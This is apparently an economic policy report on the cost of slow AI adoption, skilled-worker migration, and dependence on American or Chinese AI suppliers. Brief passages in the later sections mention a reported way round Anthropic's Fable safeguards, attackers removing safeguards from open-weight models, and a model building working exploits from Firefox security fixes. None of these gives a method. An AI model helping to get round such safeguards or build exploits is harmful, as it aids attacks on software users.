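The ban shows that some professionals had come to depend on ChatGPT within five months of its release, but its effects are a poor measure of what a decade of slow adoption would do. Programmers could easily evade it, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, still worked, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. A sudden ban also interrupts work in progress, which exaggerates the loss compared with never having had the tool. But a month is too short to show most of the expected losses from adopting late, such as firms failing to redesign their procedures, missing a generation of training or losing foreign customers.

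### The cost of waiting

If slow adoption of AI by firms cuts a country's annual income growth from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent, its income after ten years will be about 5 per cent lower than it would have been. The standard calculation gives roughly this loss for low adoption by firms when the savings are large. The loss is smaller on the ECB's figures, which put the difference between broad and slower adoption at 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points a year. That would leave the euro area's income 1.5 to 2 per cent lower after a decade.

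A government that waits two years and then proceeds at full speed loses less than one that is slow throughout. If AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year to growth for ten years after a country starts, and nothing after that, a country that starts two years late is 0.8 per cent poorer for most of the decade and catches up in the twelfth year. The shortfalls add up to about 8 per cent of one year's income, or $80 billion for an economy of $1 trillion.

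Waiting also saves money. Any given level of AI becomes cheaper each year, later models are better, and a late adopter may be able to run a capable open-weight model on its own computers. These savings matter far more to a poor country than to a rich one. At $240 a year for each person, two years of subscriptions cost 0.8 per cent of a year's income in a country where the average is $60,000, a tenth of what the country would lose by waiting. Where the average income is $1,500, they cost 32 per cent of a year's income, four times the loss. A poor country's government would be wise to let the price fall first, or to pay only for the workers who would gain most.

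AI subscriptions usually cost a firm less than retraining people and changing how they work. Those changes also take longer, and the gains come afterwards, as they did with factory electrification. Waiting only postpones this expense, though a late adopter may avoid buying a system that soon becomes obsolete. Waiting also delays preparation that takes years and can't be bought later, such as building up a decade of clean patient records in a hospital.

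A ministry can therefore put off a long contract for today's models and lose little, since later ones will be better and probably cheaper. It would lose more by delaying work such as digitising its records, training its staff and running small trials to see where AI helps, because this work takes time and stays useful whichever supplier it chooses.

The case for adopting AI quickly is stronger if early adopters keep increasing their lead than if they only get the same gains sooner. Their lead could grow if they use AI to improve both their products and the way they use AI, and each year of delay could then set late adopters back more than the last. There is good evidence that the gap in AI use between the most active firms and typical ones is widening, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. There is not yet good evidence of a similar widening in output.

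### When foreign customers automate

A country can also lose income when other countries adopt AI. If American banks and airlines use AI to answer customers' calls, countries whose call centres used to do that work lose business, however quickly their own firms adopt AI.

The first signs may be visible in call centres. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009, only the last eight had fewer workers than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

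In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in step with other office and administrative work. Since ChatGPT appeared, other office work has kept growing while call-centre employment has stalled or fallen. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI is responsible, but a general slump would have hit both kinds of work, so the comparison strengthens the case. The head of the outsourcing company TaskUs has also said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent.

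Workers who leave call centres in these countries rarely move up. Only 10.8 per cent of those who change jobs reach technical support, customer success, or software and data, where typical pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The trend is the opposite in the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of such services. Its contact centres and related business services added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to economist J.C. Punongbayan's Straits Times column, *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion. Rogelberg (2026) also found overseas call-centre employment still growing fast in August, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

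Both accounts can be right. Companies may be cutting call centres at home and moving some of the remaining work to cheaper countries, which would shrink the world total while the Philippine total grows. The Philippine figures are for 2025, before the steepest fall in Revelio's data. They also include office work other than answering calls and come from industry associations, which have a reason to sound confident. Punongbayan warns that the totals do not isolate the effect of AI, because hiring might have been stronger without it.

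The industry had aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. Reaching the original target would now take growth of about 9.6 per cent a year. Punongbayan sees the cut partly as a correction of an unrealistic target, since the new figure requires about 4 per cent a year and the industry grew by 3.7 per cent in 2025. He also points to proposals in Washington to discourage American companies from sending calls abroad, which could reduce hiring even if AI had no effect.

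Adopting AI may help Philippine firms keep their customers without saving every job. In a 2025 study that Punongbayan cites, customer support workers with AI assistance resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. If the number of problems stayed the same, a firm with 100 workers would need only 87. It would keep all 100 only if lower prices or better service brought in 15 per cent more work. Punongbayan therefore recommends moving into services that need more knowledge and judgment, such as healthcare administration and financial analysis. He also recommends that employers pay for apprenticeships, because AI may take over the simple tasks on which new recruits used to learn.

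## Would skilled workers leave a country that is slow to adopt AI?

Slow adoption of AI would probably drive away few skilled workers by itself, though more would leave if it held down their pay. This is an inference, because there seems to be no published study measuring how a country's adoption of AI affects emigration. Osborne spoke of the workforce, which includes nurses, accountants and electricians, but most of the available figures track AI specialists, meaning people who build AI systems or have professional AI skills.

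AI specialists are a small group everywhere. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* found the highest concentration in Israel, where they make up 2.1 per cent of LinkedIn members. A country could therefore lose many of its AI researchers while nearly everyone else stays, or keep them while losing other skilled workers, such as nurses.

### When moving pays

Economists usually start from a model that A. D. Roy proposed in 1951 to explain how people choose occupations, and that George Borjas applied to migration in 1987. In this model, a person moves when the extra pay abroad exceeds the cost of moving. That cost includes visas and flights, as well as the value the person places on staying near family and speaking their own language.

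| Situation | Pay at home | Pay abroad | Gain after moving cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 50 | 5 | Goes |
| AI raises pay at home only | 36 | 50 | −1 | Stays |
| AI raises pay in both countries | 36 | 55 | 4 | Goes |
| AI raises pay abroad only | 30 | 55 | 10 | Goes |

Osborne warned about the last situation, but this person would have left anyway. Slow adoption changes the decision only for people whose moving cost is between 20 and 25, who would have stayed when the pay gap was 20 but leave when it is 25. Fast adoption doesn't guarantee that people stay, either. In the third situation, pay rises by a fifth at home and only a tenth abroad, and the person still leaves.

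The losses that economists expect from slow adoption are smaller than the changes in this table. If firms' slow adoption left pay 5 per cent lower after ten years, pay at home would be 28.5 instead of 30, and the gap would grow from 20 to 21.5. Most people would need a very large raise to emigrate, so suppose that moving costs are spread evenly between 0 and 200. The share of workers who would gain by leaving then rises from 10 to 10.75 per cent. In a workforce of a million, that is 7,500 more people, on top of the 100,000 who would already have gained by leaving.

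Borjas was mainly interested in who leaves. Suppose an average programmer earns 30 at home and 40 abroad, while an outstanding one earns 45 at home and 90 abroad. If moving costs 15, only the outstanding programmer gains by moving. So if AI raised top salaries mainly abroad, a country could lose its best people even if average pay hardly changed. But in several of the studies that Stanford HAI reviews, less experienced workers gained most from AI tools. If pay follows the same pattern, the pay gap between good and average workers will shrink, and the best will have less reason to leave.

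### Where AI specialists are moving

Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates gained the most AI specialists in 2025 relative to their number of LinkedIn members. Hungary, Slovakia, India, Bulgaria and Israel lost the most. The figures are uncertain because Stanford HAI publishes two sets for the same measure and year. Luxembourg's net gain per 10,000 members is 5.23 in one set and 7.76 in the other, while Canada's is 1.23 and 0.07. Both sets rank Luxembourg first and the Emirates second, so the top of the ranking is more reliable than the middle.

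The countries that lost AI specialists lost a small share of them. India's net loss in a year was 1.28 per 10,000 LinkedIn members, or roughly 1.3 per cent of the about 101 per 10,000 it has. Israel's net loss was about 0.5 per cent. The United Arab Emirates had a net gain of at least 4.6 per cent, which is a lot for one year.

The talent analytics firm Zeki compiles a narrower series, which excludes China and covers people who have visibly contributed to AI through research, datasets or new models. According to Stanford HAI, the American net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, still the largest of any country in the series. Britain gained 5.2 and Saudi Arabia 3.1, while India lost 16.9 and Canada 7.1. These figures appear to be monthly averages. If so, America gained about 310 people in 2025, or 0.14 per cent of the 220,520 it already had, and India lost about 200 of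 its 50,460.

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. Those percentages probably refer to Zeki's net flow rather than to arrivals, because they are close to the 92 per cent fall in that series since 2022. A net flow can shrink because fewer people arrive, more people leave, or both. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reports that departures have caught up with arrivals.

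The American decline casts doubt on the idea that AI specialists move to wherever AI is advancing fastest. Private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025, more than twenty times as much as in China, which ranked second. Yet America's net gain of researchers shrank throughout the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT. Researchers may have found good jobs in more places as the technology spread, and American technology companies also cut many jobs in late 2022 and 2023.

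Skilled graduates in general still go to the United States more than anywhere else. *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2026) used LinkedIn's advertising data to map where graduates of 1,504 ranked universities in 102 countries had moved. The United States attracted 38.4 per cent of those who went abroad, followed by Britain with 7.9 per cent, Canada with 6.8 and the United Arab Emirates with 5.2. Relative to population, the Emirates attracted roughly four times as many as the United States.

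### Do AI specialists follow AI use, money or visas?

The United Arab Emirates fits Osborne's warning best, since it ranks first in the share of people who use AI and strongly attracts specialists. The table compares Microsoft's estimates of AI use in 2026 with the two measures of specialists' movements in 2025.

| Country | Working-age people who use AI | Net gain of AI specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn members | Net gain of AI researchers and inventors (Zeki) |
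|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | 73.3% | 4.4 to 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Spain | 45.1% | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2.6 |
| South Korea | 40.6% | −0.35 | −1.8 |
| United States | 33.0% | 0.9 to 1.2 | 26.0 |
| Japan | 24.7% | No figure | 0.0 |

A larger share of people use AI in South Korea than in the United States, but South Korea loses specialists on both measures. Japan has low use and no net loss of researchers. Singapore, which ranks second in AI use, gained AI specialists on LinkedIn but lost leading researchers. High use by the public evidently doesn't stop specialists from leaving, but five or six countries are too few to settle the matter, and a proper test would also need to control for income.

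Private investment explains these movements little better. Israeli AI companies attracted $3.6 billion in 2025, about four times as much per person as Britain's, yet Israel lost specialists while Britain gained them. War is a more likely reason for Israel's losses than a shortage of AI. The Emirates were not among the fifteen countries with the most private AI investment, but Stanford HAI's figures exclude public money, and Gulf governments spend heavily on AI.

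Pay and the freedom to move explain more of the pattern, at least in Europe. Luxembourg and Switzerland pay some of the highest wages in the world, and both gain AI specialists. Hungary and Slovakia border Austria, where wages are much higher and their citizens can work without a visa. Austria gained between 0.9 and 1.5 specialists per 10,000 LinkedIn members. But Poland and the Czech Republic gained a few specialists in 2025 even though they pay less than Germany. The Emirates levy no income tax on salaries and have offered long-term residence to skilled foreigners since 2019, so their success may have little to do with how many residents use ChatGPT.

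The United States has recently made entry more expensive. In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition to bring in a worker from abroad on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled employees. The order was initially for one year. For the 2026 visa lottery, the government also gave better odds to applicants with higher-paid job offers.

These changes affect AI specialists much less than other skilled workers. Spread over the six years that an H-1B holder can normally stay, the fee comes to about $16,700 a year. That adds 3 per cent to the cost of employing a researcher who earns $500,000, but 21 per cent for an engineer who earns $80,000. An Indian engineer who stays at home because no American employer will pay the fee would stay whether or not Indian firms used AI.

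The new rules cannot have started the American decline, because Tech.co dates it to late 2022. If the 80 per cent drop in the last year refers to Zeki's series, the net gain was still about 130 in 2024, and roughly two-thirds of the fall from the 2022 peak happened before 2025. The rules may have made the decline steeper since. The consultancy BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) finds that moves abroad by people with doctorates in any subject fell by 19 per cent this year, the steepest drop of any category. English-speaking destinations lost ground to continental Europe. Britain, Canada and Australia had also tightened their immigration rules, so American policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

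### How mobile internet affected the wish to leave

For the workforce as a whole, the closest evidence comes from an earlier technology. In *Mobile Internet Access and the Desire to Emigrate*, Adema, Aksoy and Poutvaara studied the spread of 3G, the first widely used fast mobile internet, between 2008 and 2018. They combined coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 606,827 people in 2,107 districts of 110 countries. Gallup had asked whether they would like to move abroad permanently if they could, and whether they planned to do so within a year. The first question suits Osborne's claim well, because he spoke of workers' willingness to stay.

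The economists compared each district with itself as coverage grew, adjusting for worldwide changes from year to year and for each district's own trend. Phone companies might have built networks first in places that were changing in other ways, so the economists also used the frequency of lightning, which slows mobile network construction but has no obvious connection with the wish to emigrate. The results were similar.

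King's College London's *Better mobile internet access increases desire to emigrate* found that when 3G coverage rose by 10 percentage points, the share of people who wanted to emigrate rose by 0.29 points and the share who planned to rose by 0.09 points. At that rate, going from no coverage to full coverage would raise desire by 2.9 points (about 13 per cent) and plans by 0.9 points (about 32 per cent). In a country with 10 million adults, 90,000 more people would plan to leave, though this estimate is imprecise, with a range of 200 to 176,000. The range for the additional number who would want to leave is 56,000 to 486,000.

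A technology that makes life more convenient can increase the wish to leave because it makes foreign opportunities easier to investigate. In the model Adema and colleagues use, people don't know at first whether they could move, and finding out takes time and money. They look into it only if the gain from moving, multiplied by the chance of being able to move, exceeds the cost of finding out. If the person who would gain 5 after moving costs has a 40 per cent chance of getting a visa and a job, the expected gain is 2. That person won't look into moving if finding out costs 3, but will if the internet cuts the cost to 1.

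Several findings support this explanation. 3G had a strong effect on people who knew nobody abroad but none on people with contacts there, who could presumably get the same information by asking. It did not lower household incomes, but people felt worse off compared with others and became less satisfied with their governments. The effect was strongest in high-income countries and among the better-off in lower-middle-income countries. In Spain, where the economists had figures for each municipality, 3G also increased actual emigration by Spanish nationals.

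AI could plausibly work in the same way. A chatbot can explain visa rules, translate a job advertisement, improve an application and help someone learn the language. OpenAI describes a Belgian cancer patient who used ChatGPT to translate medical reports between three languages, understand reimbursement rules and arrange to collect a prescription in Germany. Someone who can do that can probably also find out how to work in Germany. A government that gave every citizen such a tool might therefore see more people apply for jobs abroad.

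But AI may add less to the wish to leave than 3G did, because most people who might emigrate can already search the internet. AI may also raise pay at home more than 3G did, and in Adema and colleagues' model, a new technology can reduce emigration if it raises local wages enough. The effect of AI on the wish to leave thus depends heavily on who adopts it, because AI makes moving easier when people use it themselves but could raise their pay at home when firms use it.

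In the poorest countries, higher pay may not keep people at home. Adema and colleagues cite Dustmann and Okatenko (2014), who found that people with higher incomes in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia were more likely to intend to move. They found no such link in Latin America, which is richer. Emigration costs money up front. If moving costs 15, a worker who saves a tenth of their salary needs five years to save enough on a salary of 30, but a little over four on a salary of 36. If adopting AI late makes a very poor country poorer, fewer of its people may be able to afford to leave, though they may want to just as much.

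Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam, the three countries whose ChatGPT subscribers use the most reasoning tokens, have all had heavy emigration for decades, so AI did not cause it. Paying subscribers are a small part of each workforce, but these cases show that a country can have a group of keen AI users and still have large-scale emigration. Some of those users may be preparing to leave.

### Leaving for better tools

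Better AI tools might also draw people abroad even if the pay is the same, because some workers care a great deal about having them. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat an experiment in which programmers did some of their work without AI. According to Stanford HAI, the attempt failed mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without it.

Employers report a more modest effect. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, a third of respondents at organisations that regularly use AI said the technology had made attracting and keeping staff easier. Another 42 per cent said it had made no difference, and most of the rest did not know. The respondents were judging their own organisations' investments, so they may have overstated the benefit.

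A programmer whose bank forbids AI can usually move to a company across town, which is much easier than moving abroad. A country would lose skilled workers over AI tools only if nearly all its employers in a profession were slow to adopt them, and if workers could not compensate by paying for their own subscriptions. This is more plausible for hospitals than for software companies, because a doctor cannot just put patients' records into a personal ChatGPT account. But doctors must usually requalify or register before they can practise abroad, which makes it harder for them to leave.

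### When the prospect of leaving helps

When skilled people emigrate, their country doesn't necessarily end up with fewer of them. In their 2012 review of the research, *Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development*, Frédéric Docquier and Hillel Rapoport explain that the chance of a well-paid job abroad makes education more valuable, so more people study, and many of them never leave.

Suppose 100 young people in a town would study computing if emigration were impossible, and 130 do so when it is possible. If a fifth of the 130 leave, 104 remain, but if two-fifths leave, only 78 do. The town ends up with more people trained in computing than it would have had without emigration as long as fewer than about 23 per cent leave. In practice, countries tend to gain when few of their people have degrees and only a small share of graduates emigrate. Small countries that lose a large share of their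 graduates usually end up worse off.

India's experience is consistent with this argument. More AI specialists leave the country than arrive, yet their share of its LinkedIn members grew by 120 per cent between 2019 and 2025, almost the fastest growth anywhere. ThePrint (2026) reports that India has the second-largest number of AI authors and inventors among the countries Zeki tracks, and that it leads the world on LinkedIn's index of AI skills. The prospect of working in California may have encouraged some of these people to study AI, but India's large software industry would have encouraged them too, so the figures don't show how much emigration contributed. Tech.co relays a forecast that India will soon gain more AI talent than it loses.

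Remote work gives skilled people an alternative to leaving. Someone who earns 30 locally and could net 35 by moving abroad (50 in pay minus 15 in moving costs) might instead stay home and earn 42 working for a foreign company. The country keeps a resident who spends money and may pay taxes there, although local employers lose a worker. Good AI tools could help such people compete for foreign clients, and most can subscribe to them without government action, but those clients might also use AI to do the work themselves.

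### Fewer first jobs

Fast adoption by firms could give young workers a reason to leave if firms hire fewer beginners. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, summarised by Stanford HAI, found that US employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to the least exposed occupations. By September 2025, the number of software developers in that age group was almost 20 per cent below its 2022 peak, while the number of older developers kept growing. A separate study of 62 million American workers found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, mostly because they hired fewer people.

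Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. Frank and colleagues (2026) found that prospects in occupations exposed to AI began to worsen in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.94 percentage points among the least exposed workers, but by only 0.30 points among the most exposed.

If AI does reduce junior hiring, the effect on migration depends on where it happens first. Young people are generally the most ready to move, since few of them have children or own homes. More of them will look abroad if firms at home stop hiring beginners, however advanced those firms are, and fewer will leave if firms in the usual destinations stop. A graduate who earns 30 at home and would spend 15 on moving needs expected pay of at least 45 abroad. A job that pays 50 meets that threshold if the chance of getting it is 95 per cent (expected pay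 of 47.5), but not if the chance is 80 per cent (expected pay of 40).

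## Must a country rely on American or Chinese AI?

Nearly every country needs American technology for some of its AI, especially the chips. But a government can run good models that neither the United States nor China can switch off. Osborne's claim about suppliers is therefore nearly true of hardware, but much less true of the applications and data that determine whether AI is useful in a hospital or a tax office.

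### Who supplies each layer

A country can get each layer of its AI from a different supplier, and some layers are much easier to replace than others.

| Layer | Main suppliers at the end of 2026 | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and other American designers; Huawei in China | Very hard, since a new chip industry takes decades to build |
| Data centres | American and Chinese cloud companies, local operators | Possible within a few years for a country with money and electricity, but it must import the chips |
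| Models | American companies for frontier models, mostly Chinese ones for the best open-weight models | Days to months, depending on how much software depends on the old model |
| Applications | Firms everywhere, including small local ones | Fairly easy, if the buyer can take its records along |
| Data | The country's own hospitals, offices and broadcasters | Foreign suppliers mostly cannot provide it |

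Even the chips are only partly American. Nvidia designs them, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML and memory mostly from South Korea. No country could make them alone, but Washington can restrict sales almost anywhere because the whole supply chain uses American technology.

Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One bottleneck is fast memory. Epoch AI, the research group behind that comparison, expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would make its output about 100 times as large. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it gets from Chinese factories, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.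 A government that wanted to build on Chinese chips would have to compete with China's own AI companies for a small supply.

The difference also shows in the data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to measure a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, since the heat these can remove indicates how much power the computers inside draw. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably in each building, and estimated that about 113,000 were in operation. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

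The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is about 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the cost so far at $6.4 billion and projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

Most governments don't need anything on this scale, because running a model takes far fewer chips than developing a frontier one. The equivalent of 1,000 H100s is enough to serve a good open-weight model to many thousands of civil servants. It would cost about $80 million at Horinger's cost per unit of computing.

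### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* lists its other findings, including an average lag of about three months in October 2025. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

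| What the researchers compared | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, average | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability, average | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | December 2026 | 177 days |

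In May, the four-month lag amounted to eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a more practical measure, the length of the jobs a model can do, based on how long they would take a person. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, and open-weight models reach the same length about 4.4 months later. Closed models can therefore handle jobs about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When a closed model can do a 12-hour job, an open-weight model can do one of about seven hours.

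Open-weight models are now good enough for a ministry that wants to draft letters or sort applications, and for much commercial work too. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that caused a sensation in January 2025. They judge that its successors from other Chinese companies, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic so much money.

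A country that relies on these models still depends on someone to keep publishing them. Epoch AI's data show that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes the weights of some Qwen models but sells others, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Chinese companies may also find it harder to keep up. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, Washington and American AI companies moved in November to stop them from using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips abroad, and training their models on the outputs of American ones. Parekh forecasts that the American lead will grow to nine months, but this is one commentator's forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag gives no sign of it yet.

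If the forecast is right, a country that relies on Chinese open-weight models would get improvements later than it does now. It would keep the models it has already downloaded, so it would be much less dependent on its supplier than a country that rents a service.

### Why buy from the leader?

The leading supplier has the best models, and a lead of a few months matters a great deal for some work, most clearly cybersecurity. In an experiment Epoch AI reported in October, GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. A defender with a frontier model can look for weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable tool. Barry measures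 that head start in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Buying from a supplier can also be cheaper than running an open-weight model, even though the model is free. Suppose a ministry's own server costs $100,000 a year and can answer 20 million questions in that time. At full capacity, each answer costs half a cent. If the staff ask only 2 million questions, each answer costs 5 cents, and a supplier that charges 2 cents is cheaper. The ministry's server becomes cheaper only above 5 million questions a year. Large suppliers spread their costs over users in many time zones, which a small country's government cannot do by itself.

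But the ministry could also pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, rather than buy from a foreign frontier company or run its own server. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so many hosting companies compete to offer the same one. Mozilla found in September that the best open-weight model was only three points behind the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60 per cent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it had a reason to pick a flattering comparison, but the scores come from an independent tester and the prices from the companies' own lists.

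The leader's greatest advantage is probably speed. A ministry can start using a subscription within days. Even Huawei, an experienced builder that makes its own chips, took 20 months at Horinger to go from starting to clear land to opening the first AI building.

### What Washington and Beijing offered

In Delhi, the American government made an argument very close to Osborne's. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the head of the White House's science and technology office said that no country can realistically make all of its own AI. He said real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available, so a country should quickly adopt the best components on sale while its own companies develop theirs. He warned governments against trying to rebuild everything from scratch "even as you are left behind".

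Kratsios promised that American companies would build infrastructure that partner countries would own. He also promised models that partners could adapt to their languages, and encryption that would keep sensitive data under their control. Because developing countries lack money and technical skills, he announced financing from several American agencies and a new branch of the Peace Corps to send them technical volunteers. Another programme would include partners' own AI companies in American export packages.

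This offer is more generous than selling subscriptions. Brookings observed that Kratsios took account of how much other countries want sovereign AI. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, an essay by a critic of American policy, argues that officials were trying to meet that demand without conceding the premise behind it. Many countries want sovereign AI partly as protection against the United States, and owning an American-built data centre protects them little if its chips, updates and best models still need American approval. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, stated the commercial aim more bluntly, saying in Delhi that he wanted the world to use American models.

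China's offer is partly diplomatic. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI and promised to share Chinese experience with developing countries. China's models are more useful, because any government can download Kimi or GLM without signing a deal with Beijing.

How a country uses a Chinese model matters more than where the model comes from. Someone who types into DeepSeek's own app sends data to a company under Chinese law, and the company can change or withdraw the service. A hospital that runs the same model on its own computers can keep the data in the building, and nobody in China can turn the model off. The model may still avoid topics that the Chinese government censors, or contain flaws that testing does not find. For a hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes, undetected flaws are a more serious problem than censorship.

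Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The app is free and needs no credit card, which matters a lot in poor countries. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, so an estimate that makes DeepSeek look popular goes against its interest.

### Two weeks without Fable

On 12 June 2026, four months after Kratsios promised partners control, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5.21pm and gave no specific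 details of the security concern.

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found only a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Foreign customers did not have to wait long. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Washington first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the government considered these firms "trusted". On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Fable was returning worldwide. It also promised to give federal authorities new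 models to test before release.

The damage was probably small for most users, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working. The order matters more as a precedent. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls, and advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Governments had long known that Washington could block chip sales, and they learned from the order that it could also withdraw a model already in use from both allies and rivals at a few hours' notice.

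Buying from several American companies gives little protection against such an order. India's Tata Group, for example, is OpenAI's infrastructure partner, and its subsidiary Tata Consultancy Services has agreed with Anthropic to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Having two suppliers protects Tata if one raises its prices or has an outage, but a single decision in Washington could still affect both. OpenAI already coordinates with the American government on where its systems may go.

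Anthropic had given about 200 organisations an early version of Mythos, which had proved unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Some of them, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access throughout, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was left without access, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

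ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September after five months of negotiations, and by then it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Anthropic had promised it access three months earlier, and by the time testing began there was a newer version, 5.1, that the agency could not use (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026)). If frontier models are six to seven months ahead of open-weight ones in cyber capability, a three-month wait uses up almost half of a defender's head start.

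Britain had an easier time, and its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The institute has skilled testers, which gives an AI company a reason to grant it early access. A smaller country that wants such access may therefore do better to build a good testing team than to sign a general partnership.

Keeping a dangerous hacking tool away from most people is reasonable, and an American company would have reason to do so even without an order. But the restrictions weaken the argument for relying on the leader, because the best models are less useful to a country that gets them late or not at all.

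### How a supplier can raise its price

A supplier can also exploit dependence by charging more. How much more depends on what it would cost the customer to leave.

Suppose a tax office pays $10 million a year for a closed model. An equally good open-weight model would cost $6 million a year to run, plus a one-off $20 million to move the office's software, records and staff. Over four years, switching would cost $44 million, or $11 million a year, so the supplier could raise its price by up to 10 per cent before the office would save money by leaving. If the office had kept its records in a standard format and its software independent of any one model, the move might cost only $8 million. Switching would then cost $8 million a year over the same period, and the supplier would have to lower its price to keep the customer.

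The tax office can therefore protect itself with its contract and its software design, without a national model. Open-weight models also benefit other countries that never use them, because they limit what closed suppliers can charge.

### Replies from Delhi

Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, said the idea that a country must choose between American and Chinese AI is a false premise that suits those two countries' companies. Before the summit, Mozilla (2026) quoted him as saying that the world could "continue to rent from a few big global corporations" or take back control. He wanted governments to invest in open-source AI, which he expected to lower their costs and make them more resilient. After the summit, he said he had found a strong desire for AI that is open, sovereign and suited to local cultures, according to Mozilla Ventures' *At the India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

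Surman has an interest too, since Mozilla makes open-source software and invests in start-ups. His own side's evidence also partly supports the two-country premise. The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and Mozilla's September review of sixteen notable open releases found that none came with the full account of training data that the official definition of open-source AI requires. A country can run and adapt such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Surman is right about who controls a model once a country has it, but Osborne's claim holds up better on who can make a very good one.

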